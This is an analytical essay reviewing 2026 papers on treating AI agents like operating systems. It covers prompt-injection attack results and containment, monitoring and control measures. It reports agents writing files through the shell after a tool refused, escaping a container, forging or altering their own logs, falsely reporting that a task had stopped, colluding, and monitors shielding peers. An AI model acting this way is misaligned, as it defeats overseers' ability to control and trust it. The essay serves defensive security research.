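*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four assistants that run on a user's own machine and accept add-ons from strangers. OpenClaw is the original, IronClaw is a version that emphasizes security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small version. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

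The researchers checked four assistants for nine protections: a narrow interface to files and hardware, isolation between processes, sandboxing, permissions for each application, network filtering, safer programming languages, a small trusted core, protected logs, and separation of instructions from data. None of the four isolated processes. Each put every tool's results into the same text for the model to read, so the output of a weather service could influence what the agent then did to a spreadsheet.

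They also tried 16 attacks on each assistant, up to three times each.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

NemoClaw's results show the limits of an outer wall. It stopped four of the five attacks meant to test sandboxing, but all five attacks on the separation between users and between tools succeeded. Nanobot, whose core is under 6,000 lines, did at least as well as IronClaw, which supports Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep designs small. (The researchers had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.)

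Pirch and colleagues say that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. That is true of IronClaw, but on OpenClaw only five of the 16 attacks worked with GPT-5.5, while all 16 worked with the open model used in the main test. The researchers had not adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Still, a more resistant model evidently makes up for some of the missing protections, at least for a while.

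In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents, which Pirch and colleagues had left out. They checked agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI for 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Only 11 worked much as they do in an operating system. Another 26 existed but depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypassed, and 14 had changed so much that the old reasoning no longer applied. The other 65 were missing, including resource limits, a way to undo a half-finished task, and a log that the agent can't alter.

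They then tested 25 of the mechanisms on the three products. With permission checks turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the workspace, but the shell did not. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. Subagents also had the same power to write outside the workspace as the agent that started them, in all 45 runs.

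The count of 65 should be treated with some caution because most of the verdicts come from reading documentation, and a virtual machine can supply some of the missing mechanisms, such as memory limits, from outside. The title is also slightly exaggerated, since an agent without a sandbox has the ambient authority of any Unix program, not the powers of the kernel.

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, while Li and colleagues treat the whole agent as the operating system and the model as its processor. Treating the model as a user makes it clearer where to put the boundary, because operating systems have always had to trust their processors. In practice, both papers put the reference monitor outside the model, since a rule in the model's instructions sits beside the text it is supposed to control.

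### Punishment, fixed code and orders from data

Human users had names, and an employer or a court could punish them. The agents that Li and colleagues studied have no identity of their own and act as whoever started them. Giving them one is fairly easy. In *The Untrusted Tenant*, the newsletter writer kenhuangus recommends a separate identity for each session, so that investigators can trace what the agent did.

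Punishment is harder to replace, because nobody knows whether the prospect of being retrained or withdrawn deters a model. Hardware protections such as bounds registers never relied on deterrence, but punishment mattered most where organizations gave people more access than their work required and counted on the threat of dismissal to prevent abuse. An agent that inherits an employee's permissions gets the same extra access, but the threat of dismissal doesn't apply to it.

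Ordinary programs had fixed code that somebody could read, test and sign. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent in effect writes many programs as it works. But Multics users also wrote new programs every day, and the kernel contained them without inspecting their code. The lack of fixed code is mainly a problem for whoever writes the access rules, because they can't study the code beforehand to find out what access the agent will need.

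Attackers could sometimes make ordinary programs take orders from their data too. They used buffer overflows to make programs run data as code, and typed database commands into website forms. Engineers responded by separating instructions from data, using non-executable memory and database queries with fixed places for values. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for an equivalent separation in agents but reports that persistent attackers have got around every attempt so far.

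In those older programs, treating data as instructions was a bug, and fixing it removed nothing users needed. But an agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, so completely separating instructions from data would make it less useful.

### Copies, coordination and persuasion

An AI agent can be copied like any other program, but some protections rely on people being different from one another. Separation of privilege, for example, requires two keys held by different parties. Suppose each key holder reviews requests and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would together miss 1%, but two copies of the same model might miss the same 10%. Giving the second key to a person or a different model recovers some of the benefit.

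People can conspire too, but it takes time, and one of them may reveal the plan. Agents can coordinate within hours if they share any place to leave messages, as OpenAI's did. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that a model monitoring other agents might protect them by not reporting their failures. Removing shared resources won't help if two copies of a model make the same choice without communicating.

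Persuasion can get an administrator to open a file, though it doesn't work on the kernel. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes role-playing games in which one person played a confined AI and another its guard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, persuaded guards to let the AI out although they would lose money by it, and other players later did the same. Only a few people played these games, so they are weak evidence of how often a real agent would succeed. Persuasion can also be less direct. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, told Kahn that an agent could sabotage research by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws.

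Models that approve an agent's actions may have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested the approving models in Claude Code and Codex CLI and found that both take text written by the agent as input. When the researchers made the approving model fail or return nonsense, the software blocked the action every time, which is the right default. They did not test whether persuasive text could get either model to approve a harmful action. The most important limits are better enforced by a sandbox than by a reviewing model, because a sandbox's restrictions don't depend on the agent's arguments.

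### What overseers can do to an agent

Developers can train a model to respect limits, which no system administrator could do to a user, but the training can go wrong without anybody noticing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent whose training left it with slightly wrong goals that appear only in situations the tests didn't cover. According to the survey, no test before release can detect such an agent. This follows from its definition of the threat, and broader tests would cover more of those situations.

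The tools for pausing an agent are unreliable. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task that was still running, and Gemini CLI had no stop command for the agent to use. Codex CLI stopped the right process each time. An overseer can avoid the problem by shutting down the whole virtual machine.

Replay is potentially the most valuable of these advantages. With a complete record, an overseer could return a model to the moment before a bad decision, run it 100 times, and change one sentence to see whether that sentence mattered, which nobody can do with an employee. But the programming agents keep their own records. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite theirs, and all three products accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session. To prevent this, the harness would have to write the log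 somewhere the agent can't reach. Even then, resuming a session restores the conversation but not the state of the machine.

Overseers can also read an agent's reasoning. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) measures monitors partly by the share of agent activity they cover and the share of bad behavior they catch. Monitors that covered 90% of the activity and caught 80% of the bad behavior in it would miss 28% of all bad behavior, assuming it was spread evenly. The written reasoning doesn't always match what the model is doing, and Shah and Flynn expect models to learn to hide more of their reasoning, so monitors may also have to examine the model's internal activity. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't examine its internal activity or retrain it.

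### Are agents adversaries?

The argument for lighter isolation is that an agent is trying to help, not attack, so a sandbox needs to stop mistakes and bad downloads. On this view, few users will accept long delays to guard against an escape that nobody is attempting. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, which trusts the host's kernel, for roughly this situation, though they expect some of the code to be hostile. They say a small virtual machine "remains the right answer" where hostile customers share a computer. Wang's employer, Multikernel Technologies, develops Sandlock and benefits if developers decide that light isolation is enough.

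Docker, on the other side, also has a product to sell. It calls agents "a new kind of tenant" that ordinary containers don't suit, and it offers a stronger sandbox for them.

Google DeepMind's evidence supports both sides. Its monitors have reviewed about a million programming tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, though they don't give a percentage. The company still plans for its agents as a bank might plan for a dishonest employee, because it can't be sure that training has worked.

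*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the stronger reply to the case for light isolation. It cites research in which agents given harmless tasks responded to obstacles by exploiting flaws, disabling defenses and bypassing software meant to stop data leaks. An agent's motives affect how often it attacks, but the sandbox still has to withstand those attacks, because an attack on the kernel is as dangerous from an agent doing a harmless task as from a spy.

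The case for light isolation is therefore weakest in its trust of the kernel, especially since OpenAI's agents used a known kernel flaw to leave a container. A light sandbox is still reasonable if the agent can't exploit such flaws or the machine holds little worth taking, whether or not the agent is an adversary. Either condition can change when a user installs a newer model or saves a password on the machine.

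### Early plans for confining AI

Researchers applied Lampson's problem to AI well before agents could run commands. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote about the "artificial intelligence confinement problem". Babcock and colleagues describe one proposed measure, which was to let the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. This limits how much information can get through, much as FIDES does with yes-or-no answers, but they thought it would make an advanced AI much less useful and harder to study.

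They wanted cheaper measures that developers might adopt when testing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In their example, an AI learning to get high scores in a Mario game finds bugs in the game, then in the simulated console, then in the computer running it, because each allows a higher score. They expected an AI that knew it was being tested to try to pass, and to look for security flaws that would give it control of the test. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this ten years later.

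Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container:

- It has no unintended ways in or out.
- The AI can't alter its logs.
- Automatic checks, which the AI can't remove, shut it down if it misbehaves.
- Developers can repeat a run exactly.
- They can restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
- Separate tests can't communicate.

OpenAI's package service failed the first and last of these. The fifth was too narrow, because cleaning the hardware doesn't remove what a model learned during training. Babcock and colleagues also recognized that testing whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Even so, they thought the AI research of 2016 needed only light measures that would take about as much effort as adding a software library. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) still found the vocabulary of containment too undeveloped for practical use.

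### Does computability theory rule out containment?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that containing an AI far more intelligent than people is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Their proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

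1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so the checker can't exist.

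The proof is correct, but like the theorem of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, it rules out only a method that works in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues compare the task to identifying "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No algorithm can do this for every program size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof. That case was still open when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, because there were about 40 programs that nobody had proved would run forever.

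Their definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because it requires the container to allow every harmless run. A sandbox without a network connection prevents all leaks over the network but also blocks harmless downloads, so it fails their definition even though it may be what its owner wants. Real programs also have time limits, and whether a program stops within a million steps is decidable, because someone can run it for a million steps and see whether it has stopped.

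More importantly, a reference monitor doesn't need to predict what a program will do. A bounds register blocks a read from location 52,000 whether or not anyone could have predicted the attempt. In the proof, the harmful act is a single operation, so a kernel that withholds that operation makes the program harmless without working out whether T stops. The seL4 proof similarly covers every program that could run on the kernel, including those whose behavior no algorithm can predict.

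Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can verify restricted kinds of programs. But they argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would need rich information about the world and the power to act on it, so the restrictions would defeat its purpose. This is a serious point, but it is about usefulness rather than computability. An agent that may send emails can do harm with an email, and no kernel can check whether the advice in it is good. A person reading the email may not be able to either, even though it is short and Turing's theorem doesn't apply to it.

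The theorem does apply to any reviewer, human or model, who reads a script and decides in advance whether it is safe. No reviewer, however capable, can be right about every script, so the limits on files and networks have to stay in force while an approved script runs.
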